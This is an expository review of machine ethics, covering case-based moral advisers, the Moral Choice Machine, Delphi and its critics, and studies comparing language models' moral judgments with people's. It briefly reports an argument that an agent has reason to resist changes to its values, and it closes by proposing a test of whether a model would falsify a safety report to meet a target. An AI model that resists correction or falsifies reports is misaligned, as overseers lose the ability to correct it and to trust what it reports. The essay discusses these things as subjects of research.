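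Evidence about deployment is thinner. In *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, Sison and Redín (2021) remarked that researchers had called such agents "imminent" in the mid-2000s and that none had appeared fifteen years later. However, they deny that a machine can be a moral agent if it follows an algorithm towards a goal that people chose for it, so their remark does not settle whether any hospital ever used an adviser like MedEthEx. The technical details that Tolmeijer and colleagues collected are more useful. Only about one system in five had a user interface, and only 27% could process their input automatically, so few people outside a laboratory could have used most of them.

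### Too little computing power

The Hokkaido papers document their technical problems well. Yahoo allowed 5,000 searches a day, and each act required five, so the system could judge at most 1,000 acts a day. This was plenty for testing 69 acts, but a chatbot with a few hundred users could have reached the limit within hours.

Storing blogs locally removed the limit but left the program with low recall. Komuda and colleagues planned to improve the searches with CAMILLA ("Common-sense Aware Morally InteLLigent Agent"), which would generalise "John killed Jim" to "a human killed a human", check that such an event was possible, and search for sentences that fit the pattern. Such a program might have judged the killing of a president from what bloggers wrote about killing other people.

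But deeper analysis of sentences took several minutes and sometimes hours. Komuda and colleagues considered doing the analysis in advance and storing the results. If each act took ten minutes, one computer could analyze about 1,000 acts in a week. That would cover many common acts, but a user could always mention one that had not been stored.

The program also needed more everyday knowledge than anyone had collected. Rzepka and Araki noted that ConceptNet, a database of common-sense facts written partly by volunteers, had only 90 English entries about restaurants and none in Japanese. They hoped to extract such knowledge from much more web text, but complained that universities could hardly get "super fast computers and millions of gigabytes of disk space".

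These complaints are good evidence of why the Hokkaido program answered so few questions, but they don't show that a faster version would have found users. They also don't explain what happened to the other systems, since GenEth learned its driving principle from six cases and SIROCCO searched an archive small enough for people to encode by hand. Tolmeijer and colleagues noted that anyone with a computer can contribute to machine ethics because the field needs no expensive equipment.

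### The work of preparing cases

The work of encoding cases for SIROCCO and judging them for GenEth is well documented, but other kinds of systems also required manual work. About three-quarters of the systems that Tolmeijer and colleagues reviewed required the user to prepare the input by hand. Manual work therefore helps explain why machine ethics rarely left the laboratory, but it does not explain why most researchers chose theories over examples.

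Within a single profession, the work of encoding cases may have been manageable. Zhong and colleagues put the number of published engineering cases available to McLaren and Ashley at 400. If encoding a case took two hours (an invented figure), one person could have encoded them all in 800 hours, or about twenty working weeks.

Finding the cases was probably harder than encoding them. Zhong and colleagues observed that collections like the engineers' are not readily available. Building a SIROCCO for nurses would first require a board that had published reasoned decisions about nursing for decades. GenEth did not depend on an archive, because an ethicist could make up the cases, but it still required ethicists who agreed about each new kind of dilemma. Rzepka and Araki complained about the cost of this supervision, but they gave no figures and were arguing for a rival method.

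### Narrow machines with narrow rules

Komuda and colleagues doubted that most machines needed moral judgment, although they were building a general moral judge themselves. They quoted the Andersons' claim that self-driving family cars and similar machines would be capable of harming people unless someone added an ethical component. They asked why, if the need was so clear, nobody had added one to the GPS systems already in cars. They accused researchers of using scenes from science fiction to excite their audience, and argued that a rule to avoid collisions was enough for a self-driving car.

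Engineers who did consider the ethics of vehicles could often express it as part of the control problem. Sarah Thornton and colleagues (2017) designed a controller that balances path tracking, passenger comfort and obedience to traffic laws. It penalizes a traffic violation by an ambulance less than the same violation by a taxi. The designers had to make a moral judgment about ambulances, but the car did not need to learn from blogs what people think of running a red light.

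Most research prototypes were a poor match for this kind of work. Almost three-quarters of the systems in the 2020 survey were not designed for any particular domain, so a manufacturer would have had to adapt them. But this can't be the whole explanation, because MedEthEx and SIROCCO were designed for specific users. They may have saved too little effort, since people still had to do the hardest part themselves.

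The claim that demand was weak is an inference from what engineers built instead. Neither survey reports that anyone asked hospitals or companies whether they had considered a moral adviser and what they would have wanted from one.

### Objections to building moral machines

Some critics argued that machine ethics had limits that better engineering would not remove. In *Limitations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2014), quoted by Tolmeijer and colleagues, Miles Brundage warned of "insufficient knowledge and/or computational resources for the situation at hand", and the Hokkaido program was short of both.

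Tolmeijer and colleagues thought designers could reduce such problems by restricting a machine to one domain. A program for engineers, for example, does not need to cover surgery or warfare. But restriction does not eliminate the problems. MedEthEx was limited to one medical dilemma and still had no entry for the danger that an infectious patient poses to others.

In a more fundamental criticism, which Sison and Redín summarise, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins (2019) examined six reasons for developing artificial moral agents and found all of them inadequate. They defined these agents as robots that can reason morally about a situation without real-time input from a user, and whose reasoning goes beyond safety and security. They wanted researchers and funders to concentrate on safe and reliable machines instead.

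One of the six reasons was that moral agents are inevitable, because machines increasingly work in places such as hospitals, where their actions can mean life or death. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins replied that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. A therapy dog works among vulnerable patients, but nobody expects it to make ethical decisions about their care. Similarly, an AI system called Corti checks callers' breathing for patterns associated with heart attacks and passes the information to a human operator, who makes the decision. They argued that if every machine that might harm someone had to be a moral agent, almost any technology would have to be one.

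Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan (2020) agreed that many potentially harmful machines do not need moral reasoning, but held that some do. Their examples included a self-driving car that has to brake in an emergency, when there is no time to consult a person. Sison and Redín answered that people decide whether to allow such cars on the road, and could require human control. They compared the cars to landmines, which governments do not have to use just because they exist.

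Formosa and Ryan are right that once people release the car, its behaviour in an emergency has moral consequences, whether or not anyone planned for them. But this does not mean that the car has to reason morally. Its designers can decide in advance how it should brake, as they would for any other safety feature. Formosa and Ryan's argument is stronger for situations that designers cannot foresee, but the example-based systems were least reliable in those situations.

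Machine ethicists had their own reasons for restraint. The Andersons did not want machines to act on questions that divide ethicists. Tolmeijer and colleagues objected that a machine does not avoid the moral question by doing nothing, because a decision not to act can also be right or wrong. Keeping machines out of disputed areas also loses any good they might do there.

Objections of principle probably did not keep the example-based systems marginal. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins published after most of this work had ended, although they drew on similar criticism from as early as 2008. The objections also apply equally to a robot that follows Kant and one that learns from cases, so they cannot explain why researchers built more of the first kind.

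Programs that only advise people, such as Truth-Teller and SIROCCO, fall outside van Wynsberghe and Robbins's definition because they leave every decision to a person. If these objections had directed the field, such programs should have become common, but only about 15% of the papers in the 2020 survey concerned systems that judge an action and leave it to a human to act. Most dealt with machines that choose or carry out actions. A quarter of a century after Truth-Teller, Tolmeijer and colleagues were still calling for more research on ethical decision support.

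### What AI-risk writers took from the work

In the citations documented here, researchers building programs that learn human morality cite writers on the risks of advanced AI, a plausible audience for their work, more often than those writers cite them. The Hokkaido group borrowed Yudkowsky's phrase "Friendly AI" in 2009. Four years later, Komuda and colleagues cited his *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) in a complaint about proposals that lacked the technical details needed to carry them out. Tolmeijer and colleagues left the term "Friendly AI" out of their search because they considered it a label for theoretical work.

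One of the seven bottom-up entries in their survey is a 2015 paper by Stuart Armstrong, a writer on AI risk, in which he proposed a way for an agent to adopt new values without interference from its existing ones. Such interference arises because an agent usually has a reason to resist any change that would stop it wanting what it wants now. Armstrong's mechanism was for changing an agent's aims, whereas McLaren, the Andersons and the Hokkaido group worked on how to compare or judge acts, and solving one problem would not have solved the other.

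Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) came closer to addressing the choice between methods. Zhong and colleagues report that the two considered decision trees and Bayesian networks, which represent how probabilities depend on each other, much easier to inspect than complicated neural networks. By this standard, GenEth's short clauses would be preferable to Guarini's hidden units. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky were arguing for transparency in general and did not assess either program.

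Neither survey describes an AI-risk writer evaluating the example-based systems, so the surveys don't show that these writers dismissed them. A plausible reason they didn't engage with the systems is that they worried mainly about what a very capable machine would try to achieve. A program that could correctly classify stealing a car as bad did little to address that worry.

### Familiar methods and missing benchmarks

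Mainstream AI researchers had several chances to notice the work. McLaren described SIROCCO in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, Guarini published in *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, and the Andersons presented GenEth at the AAAI conference in 2014. The Hokkaido group published in less prominent venues. Rzepka and Araki's 2015 paper appeared at a workshop, and in it they appealed for the attention of cognitive computing researchers.

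Zhong and colleagues called case-based reasoning "noticeably outdated" in machine ethics and believed that machine learning had displaced it. The dates do not fit this explanation very well, because case-based work was already scarce before machine learning became common in the field. The two case-based entries in their bottom-up category are from 1994 and 2003, and the 2020 survey adds two other papers that use the method, both from 2008. All seven systems that the 2020 survey calls bottom-up date from 2014 or later. Case-based reasoning also did not disappear completely. A 2024 design for an eldercare robot uses stored cases and expert knowledge to decide when the robot may bend a rule.

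Tolmeijer and colleagues explained the preference for theories more simply, saying that it is much easier to encode general rules than to build a system that can handle unforeseen cases. Duties also translate readily into the logical methods of classical AI. They urged researchers to justify their choice of technology by more than familiarity, which suggests that habit played a part. They based this interpretation on a close reading of the papers and did not ask the builders why they had chosen their methods.

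An interested machine learning researcher would have had trouble joining in. Researchers in that field commonly compare methods on the same data, but machine ethics had no benchmarks, few data sets and no agreement on the correct answers, according to Tolmeijer and colleagues. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, likewise found no consensus on which ethical theory suits which domain. The Andersons wrote their own dilemmas and the Hokkaido group its own lists of acts, so an outsider could not show that a new program was better than both. Tolmeijer and colleagues also saw clusters of researchers who confirmed each other's assumptions and had little contact with other clusters.

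The example-based systems lacked a test that different groups could share, but they did not stay marginal for lack of testing. Most of the bottom-up papers that Zhong and colleagues examined included an evaluation, while nearly half of the top-down papers did not. By 2025, Zhong and colleagues could report that researchers using data-driven methods had started to evaluate their programs on existing data sets and to build on one another's work.

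## Later experiments that tested the same assumptions at larger scale

Two later projects resemble the early systems closely enough to test the assumptions behind them. The Moral Choice Machine, like the Hokkaido programs, looked for moral opinions in text that people had written for other purposes. Delphi, like Guarini's network, learned from short descriptions of acts labeled with human verdicts, but it had 1.7 million examples, compared with 59 training cases for Guarini's later network. Both projects could process phrases that nobody had prepared for them, so they help to separate failures caused by early technology from failures caused by the assumptions.

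### Moral associations in sentence embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or a sentence. A neural network learns from large amounts of text to produce these lists, and expressions with similar meanings get similar lists. For example, the embedding of "Can I steal a car?" should be closer to that of "May I take his car?" than to that of "It rained all day".

Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues (2019), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, investigated whether embeddings also contain moral opinions. In a longer article with the same title, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020) described how the machine scores an act:

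1. It puts the act into a question, such as "Should I murder people?"
2. It computes embeddings of the question and of two opposite answers, one meaning yes and one meaning no. Each embedding has 512 numbers.
3. It compares the question with each answer by taking the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
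4. It subtracts one result from the other:

score = cos(question, yes) − cos(question, no)

If the two cosines are 0.52 and 0.61 (invented figures), the score is −0.09, and the machine classifies murder as something one should not do. The final score is an average over ten question-and-answer pairs, because "Is it okay to" and "Is it recommended to" can give different results.

This method solves the Hokkaido group's problem of missing answers, since it produces a score for any phrase, even if nobody has written about the act. It also gives "kill time" a positive score and "kill people" a negative one, although nobody specified which nouns matter. People therefore do not have to list every relevant feature in advance, at least for distinctions this simple.

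Schramowski and colleagues first checked the scores without human judges. They took about 20,000 verbs from a model trained on Google News and measured how close each one was to lists of positive and negative words. The most positive verbs also scored high on the Moral Choice Machine, and the most negative scored low. But the word lists came from psychological tests of general liking, including one that found people prefer flowers to insects. The check therefore shows that the machine can distinguish pleasant verbs from unpleasant ones, which is not quite the same as distinguishing right from wrong. The Hokkaido programs had a similar weakness when they counted words for joy and sadness.

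The group also retrained the encoder on other texts, including books from different centuries, news from three recent decades, the Bible and the constitutions of 193 countries. The scores changed with the source. This supports the view that text records moral opinion, but it counts against treating that record as a standard of what is right. A machine trained on one century's books reproduces that century's views, and its scores can't be used to determine whether those views are better than another century's.

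*BERT has a Moral Compass* (2019) applied the approach to a newer language model, Google's BERT. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021), Schramowski, Turan and colleagues replaced the yes and no answers with a single "moral direction". They computed embeddings for questions about selected acts, such as stealing, lying and helping, and found the direction in which these embeddings varied most, much as Guarini had analysed his network's hidden units. An act's score is its position along this direction.

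This time people took part. Twenty-nine students answered 117 yes-or-no questions about acts with and without context, and a second group answered online. The scores correlated well with both groups' answers. This supports the Hokkaido group's premise better than the comparison with word lists did, because BERT had received no moral labels in training. However, the researchers had deliberately chosen positive, neutral and negative acts to find the direction, so it is not surprising that the main difference among the acts was moral, and that difference accounted for only about a quarter of the variation.

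Schramowski and colleagues warned that such models do not show what is right or wrong and should not give people advice. Later work found moral information in larger models too. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study that identified categories such as care and fairness from the models' internal activity.

### How Delphi learned from 1.7 million judgments

The Allen Institute for AI released Delphi in October 2021 as a paper and a public website. A user typed in an act and received a short verdict, such as "it's rude". The original paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), called its training data the Commonsense Norm Bank. The developers compiled it from existing collections in which crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, had judged everyday situations:

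| Collection | Contents | Examples in the Norm Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Everyday situations and rules of thumb about them | 1.5 million |
| Moral Stories | Short stories with a moral and an immoral action | 144,000 |
| Social Bias Frames | Social media posts labelled for offensive implications | 28,000 |
| ETHICS | Clear-cut everyday cases | 21,000 |

The peer-reviewed paper *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the team used rules to generate some of the 1.7 million examples from others, so they do not represent 1.7 million separate human decisions. For instance, a program changed "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and labelled the new statement false. Other examples combined an act with a context or turned a statement into a question.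 These additions teach a network to cope with varied phrasing but add no new moral opinions.

The team started with a version of T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, that other researchers had trained further on questions about everyday knowledge. They then trained it on the Norm Bank. The earlier training on questions supplied everyday knowledge, which the Hokkaido group had lacked. Judging whether one may ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin, for example, requires knowing that this is dangerous.

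Delphi classifies an act as good, bad or discretionary (up to the individual) and generates a few words of text. For the main scores, Jiang and colleagues combined "good" and "discretionary" into one class, so calling a discretionary act good did not count as an error. The headline accuracy is 92.8% on 1,000 examples not seen in training. The paper describes this figure as a match with crowdworkers' labels, but according to its methods section, three new crowdworkers judged whether each answer was plausible, which is an easier standard to meet.

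On the same test, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 60.2% without examples and 82.8% with 30 examples in its prompt, while GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples. All these models are now old, so the comparison does not show that a current model would need a special moral data set.

Delphi reached 86.9% with only 0.1% of the training examples, at most about 1,700, and 93.2% with the full set. A few thousand judged cases can therefore teach a network a lot if it has already learned much about language and everyday life. Guarini's network had no such prior learning, which probably limited it at least as much as the number of cases did.

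Delphi's verdicts also changed with context. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations of this kind, and whenever a new detail shifted people's judgments, Delphi's judgments shifted in the same direction. Delphi had learned which differences matter for many ordinary acts, which supports the assumption that a program can extend verdicts from old cases to similar new ones. The result does not settle the dispute over particularism, because a generalist can say that the bear's death still counts against the act but the child's life matters more.

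### Small changes in wording

Visitors to the website soon found verdicts that were hard to defend. The Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reported that Delphi called spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children reasonable, $15,000 or $15 million okay, and $15 billion wasteful. *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us*, in the magazine *Nautilus*, reported that Delphi judged "becoming a robot" bad but "becoming a cyborg" acceptable. Delphi's developers also found that it had trouble with unlawful acts, such as running a red light because one is in a hurry, according to *Discover* magazine.

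Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for one type of failure by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, or about 105, most often when they concerned poor or homeless people or people from regions in conflict. When the team changed "have the right" to "should have the right", disagreement fell to 0.2%. Part of the problem was therefore ambiguity, since the original wording can also be read as a factual claim, which is false under some governments. But the new wording still produced some errors about homeless people and North Koreans, which the ambiguity does not explain.

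Guarini had found the same problem on a small scale: his network could treat Jack's killings differently from Jill's. In both systems, details that should not have mattered affected which cases the network treated as similar. Guarini balanced the two names by hand, while the Delphi team had crowdworkers check and correct answers to 78,131 queries from the public website, many of them about race and gender, and trained an improved version on the results. Disagreement on the original statements fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. The additional data helped only because people had noticed a fault and decided which data to add.

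### Whether an average of judgments is an ethics

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argued that better accuracy would not fix Delphi. They considered it a category error to treat moral judgment like a well-known contest in which the average of people's guesses came very close to the true weight of an ox. Moral verdicts cannot be checked in any way comparable to weighing an ox. They gave the example of prejudice against Roma people, which most people in some parts of Europe share. A model trained on judgments from those places could inherit the prejudice and still score well.

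They also argued that societies form their ethics through debate and dissent. The abolition of slavery required people to reject a view that others around them accepted, but dissenters cannot argue with an average of existing judgments. The crowdworkers are not accountable for the model's verdict, because none of them gave it, and the model is not accountable either.

Averaging can even produce a set of verdicts that no reasonable person could hold. In this invented example, three people are considering a false story that friends tell a woman to keep her surprise party secret:

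| | Is lying always wrong? | Is the story a lie? | Is it wrong to tell the story? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's views are consistent, but different majorities hold that lying is always wrong, that the story is a lie, and that telling it is fine. A network trained on majority labels would learn all three verdicts. The early tests could not reveal this inconsistency because they scored each act separately.

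The objection from debate is stronger than the comparison with the ox. Someone who believes in moral facts can reject the comparison, but still has to explain how a system that only reproduces average opinion could discover that the average is wrong. The objection directly undermines the assumption that recorded opinion can stand in for what is right. It is weaker against using such a model to survey opinion, and Talat and colleagues accepted that one might help researchers describe a population's views. They denied that Delphi only described views, because "it's wrong" is a moral judgment rather than a report of what people think.

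Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023) surveyed 92 papers on morality in natural language processing in *Values, Ethics, Morals?*. They listed eleven whose stated approach was descriptive or applied ethics but which ended up passing moral judgment on new situations. Two of the eleven were about Delphi.

### Whose morality Delphi learned

In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır gave Delphi questionnaires that psychologists use to measure people's moral views. They turned each statement into several differently worded prompts and averaged the results, so that one odd phrasing would not skew the score.

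Delphi's answers gave most weight to personal autonomy, care and fairness, and less to loyalty, authority and purity. Delphi agreed with every statement that everybody's welfare matters equally, and with none that allowed harming one person for the greater good. This pattern is typical of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners. The annotators appear to have been mostly young, white, college-educated Americans, and earlier research had found that crowdworkers on the same platform lean liberal. The developers had hoped for diverse judgments, but Fraser and colleagues suspected that combining the annotators' answers into a single label had removed that diversity.

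A single label can hide disagreement, as Delphi's answers on abortion show. Press reports quoted an early version as calling abortion murder, while a later version called it acceptable. In a 2021 poll that Fraser and colleagues cite, 59% of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases and 39% wanted it to be illegal in all or most. Either label leaves out the views of tens of millions of people. The Hokkaido programs would have labeled an act with such a split as ambiguous.

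Delphi's answers to the questionnaires only partly predicted its verdicts on longer stories. Because it had rejected every statement in favour of harming one person to help others, Fraser and colleagues expected it to reject diverting a runaway trolley from five workers towards one. It answered "It's ok", though it rejected pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. They also expected it to accept harmless but disgusting acts, such as a family eating its dead dog, but it rejected all five examples. It also labelled 11 of 16 breaches of convention as wrong, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. If Delphi had learned a short list of general principles, as the Andersons hoped their programs would, its answers should have been more consistent.

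### The Delphi team's reply

The developers first responded by adding disclaimers to the website and updating the software to block racist and sexist verdicts. Jiang and colleagues replied more fully in their 2025 article, whose co-authors include the philosopher Regina Rini. They state that Delphi predicts the judgments of particular American participants, that the researchers do not endorse those judgments, and that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. They defend the bottom-up method partly because it limits the influence of the researchers' own values, whereas a designer who writes rules has to decide which principles to consider.

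The Delphi team also appeals to Rawls, who in 1951 proposed looking for common patterns in many people's judgments of particular cases. He later argued that such judgments can contain shared prejudices, so principles of justice must also be able to correct the judgments. The team accepts this and presents Delphi as only the first half of Rawls's method.

The second half of the project was a hybrid program. Given "shooting a bear to save your child", it rephrases the act and splits it into parts, such as "shooting a bear" and "save your child". It collects Delphi's verdict on each version and part, then applies rules based on ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including "do not kill". Because some of the resulting verdicts contradict each other, the program searches for the set with the least conflict and derives its answer from that. A user can trace which rule or part led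 to the answer, which Guarini's network did not allow. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on deliberately difficult queries from the website but fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank.

The reply concedes most of the critics' points about bias. The hybrid program supports the early theorists' expectation that designers would need both principles and examples, but it does not fully answer Talat and colleagues. The team's values still entered at each step, when they chose the data sets, combined the labels and selected Gert's principles. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a later review, repeats the criticism that the developers presented Delphi as a future source of moral judgment, which goes well beyond describing what crowdworkers think.

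### Agreement between language models and people

Researchers now mostly test general-purpose language models, which learned moral vocabulary as part of their general training. Machidon (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave people and several current models 500 cases derived from ETHICS, one of Delphi's sources, and collected their verdicts and reasons. The models often reached the same verdict as the human majority, but even then they systematically gave different weight to considerations such as harm, respect, promises and whether an excuse was relevant.

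This result matters for every early system whose builders measured success by matching verdicts. Two judges who agree about a broken promise for different reasons may disagree about a new case where only one of those reasons applies. People's stated reasons are an imperfect guide to how they reached a verdict, especially if Haidt is right that most reasons come afterwards. Still, the result shows that a high score on familiar cases is weak evidence of how a system will judge unfamiliar ones.

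Agreement on verdicts also depends on which cases the researchers choose. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo and Röttger (2025) compared models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas. The models reproduced human judgments only where people largely agreed with each other, and they drew on a narrower range of values. These findings support the Andersons' decision to work with cases on which there is consensus, but they weaken the hope that more text would let a machine represent a divided public. Russo and Röttger improved the match by 64.3%, but to do so they had to give the models profiles of the values people had expressed.

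Comparisons with experts are harder to interpret. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, in which people could perceive a model's moral advice as equal to or better than a professional ethicist's. This shows that the advice is persuasive or well written, but not that it is correct. It also raises the old problem of identifying moral experts without relying on non-experts' judgments.

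Research from 2024 found that larger models matched human moral and political values more closely. But *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared a wide range of models with a nationally representative sample of people and found that more capable models differed more from people. The studies used different models and methods, so the newer one does not simply refute the older, but it does make it risky to assume that a more capable model will reflect people's views more accurately.

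### Emotion, language and famous dilemmas

Current models are still sensitive to how someone presents a case. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven models with emotional framings. The models judged acts more acceptable when the framing was positive and less acceptable when it was negative, and the effect reversed up to 20% of their yes-or-no verdicts. More capable models shifted less, and human annotators showed no such systematic shift.

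The Hokkaido programs had a cruder form of this fault, since some versions counted emotional words that had nothing to do with the act. Twenty years of progress in language processing have made that mistake avoidable, but the newer result shows that emotional words near an act can still influence the verdict on it.

*Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2025 study in which models' judgments matched people's well when the questions were in some languages and poorly when they were in others. The paper also describes the Moral Machine, an online study that collected decisions about self-driving cars from people in 230 countries. People everywhere tended to favour saving more lives and saving humans over animals, but other preferences varied, and the countries fell into three broad groups.

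Rzepka and Araki had hoped to detect local prejudices by comparing results from different languages. But if one of today's models gives different answers in Japanese and English, the difference may reflect the two cultures, or it may only mean that the model represents one of them badly. Finding out which would require asking Japanese and English speakers.

Well-known dilemmas make the models look more consistent. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that seven of eight models would divert the trolley and one declined to choose. Six would not push the man off the bridge, Google's Gemini would, and one declined to choose. When pressed, all eight approved of Heinz, who steals a drug to save his wife in Kohlberg's best-known dilemma. But people have published discussions of these dilemmas for decades, so the models have probably learned the usual answers.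 The results are better evidence of what commentators tend to say than of how a model would judge a new dilemma.

### Language models and the engineers' cases

*ProEthica* is the closest successor to SIROCCO among the systems described here. It uses language models for much of the encoding that people once did by hand, but its designers still had to choose which kinds of component to extract. The design therefore relies on a weaker form of the assumption that people can list the relevant features in advance, since people choose broad categories and the model finds the details.

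*Canary in the Mine* (2025) used a language model to help survey disciplinary complaints to the Quebec order of engineers. Such a survey can show what engineers get into trouble for. However, McLaren and Ashley relied on the review board's explanations of how a provision applied to particular facts, which complaints do not contain.

### Judgment and conduct

Komuda and colleagues assumed that a machine that knows what is right will do it, and some work with Delphi supports a limited version of this. Jiang and colleagues had a language model propose several continuations of a story and used Delphi to choose the most morally positive one. Human raters scored the resulting stories 12.1% to 30.5% higher for considerate behaviour than the best alternatives. Other researchers used Delphi to steer agents away from harmful actions in a text-based game. In both cases, the designers made the system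 act on Delphi's verdicts, and a simple household robot would need the same instruction.

A general-purpose language model can produce both moral verdicts and actions without any such link. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites a 2024 study that found "moral hypocrisy" in models, or gaps between the abstract principles they endorsed and their judgments of concrete cases. If a model's principles do not reliably predict its judgments, there is little reason to expect them to predict its actions. But the study only compared models' answers with each other, so it did not test their actions directly.

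People's answers are also an imperfect guide to how they act. Talat and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which participants chose differently when they faced a moral dilemma in virtual reality than when they read it as text. Fraser and colleagues noted that a designer who knows that 70% of annotators approve of an act still does not know what the machine should do.

The studies described here support the claim that machines can learn to predict many moral judgments, but leave open whether a machine that makes the right judgment will act on it. A proper test, which none of these studies ran, would first ask a model whether it is wrong to falsify a safety report, then give it a job in which falsifying one would help it reach its target. Researchers would have to repeat this with many acts and compare the model's answers with its actions.
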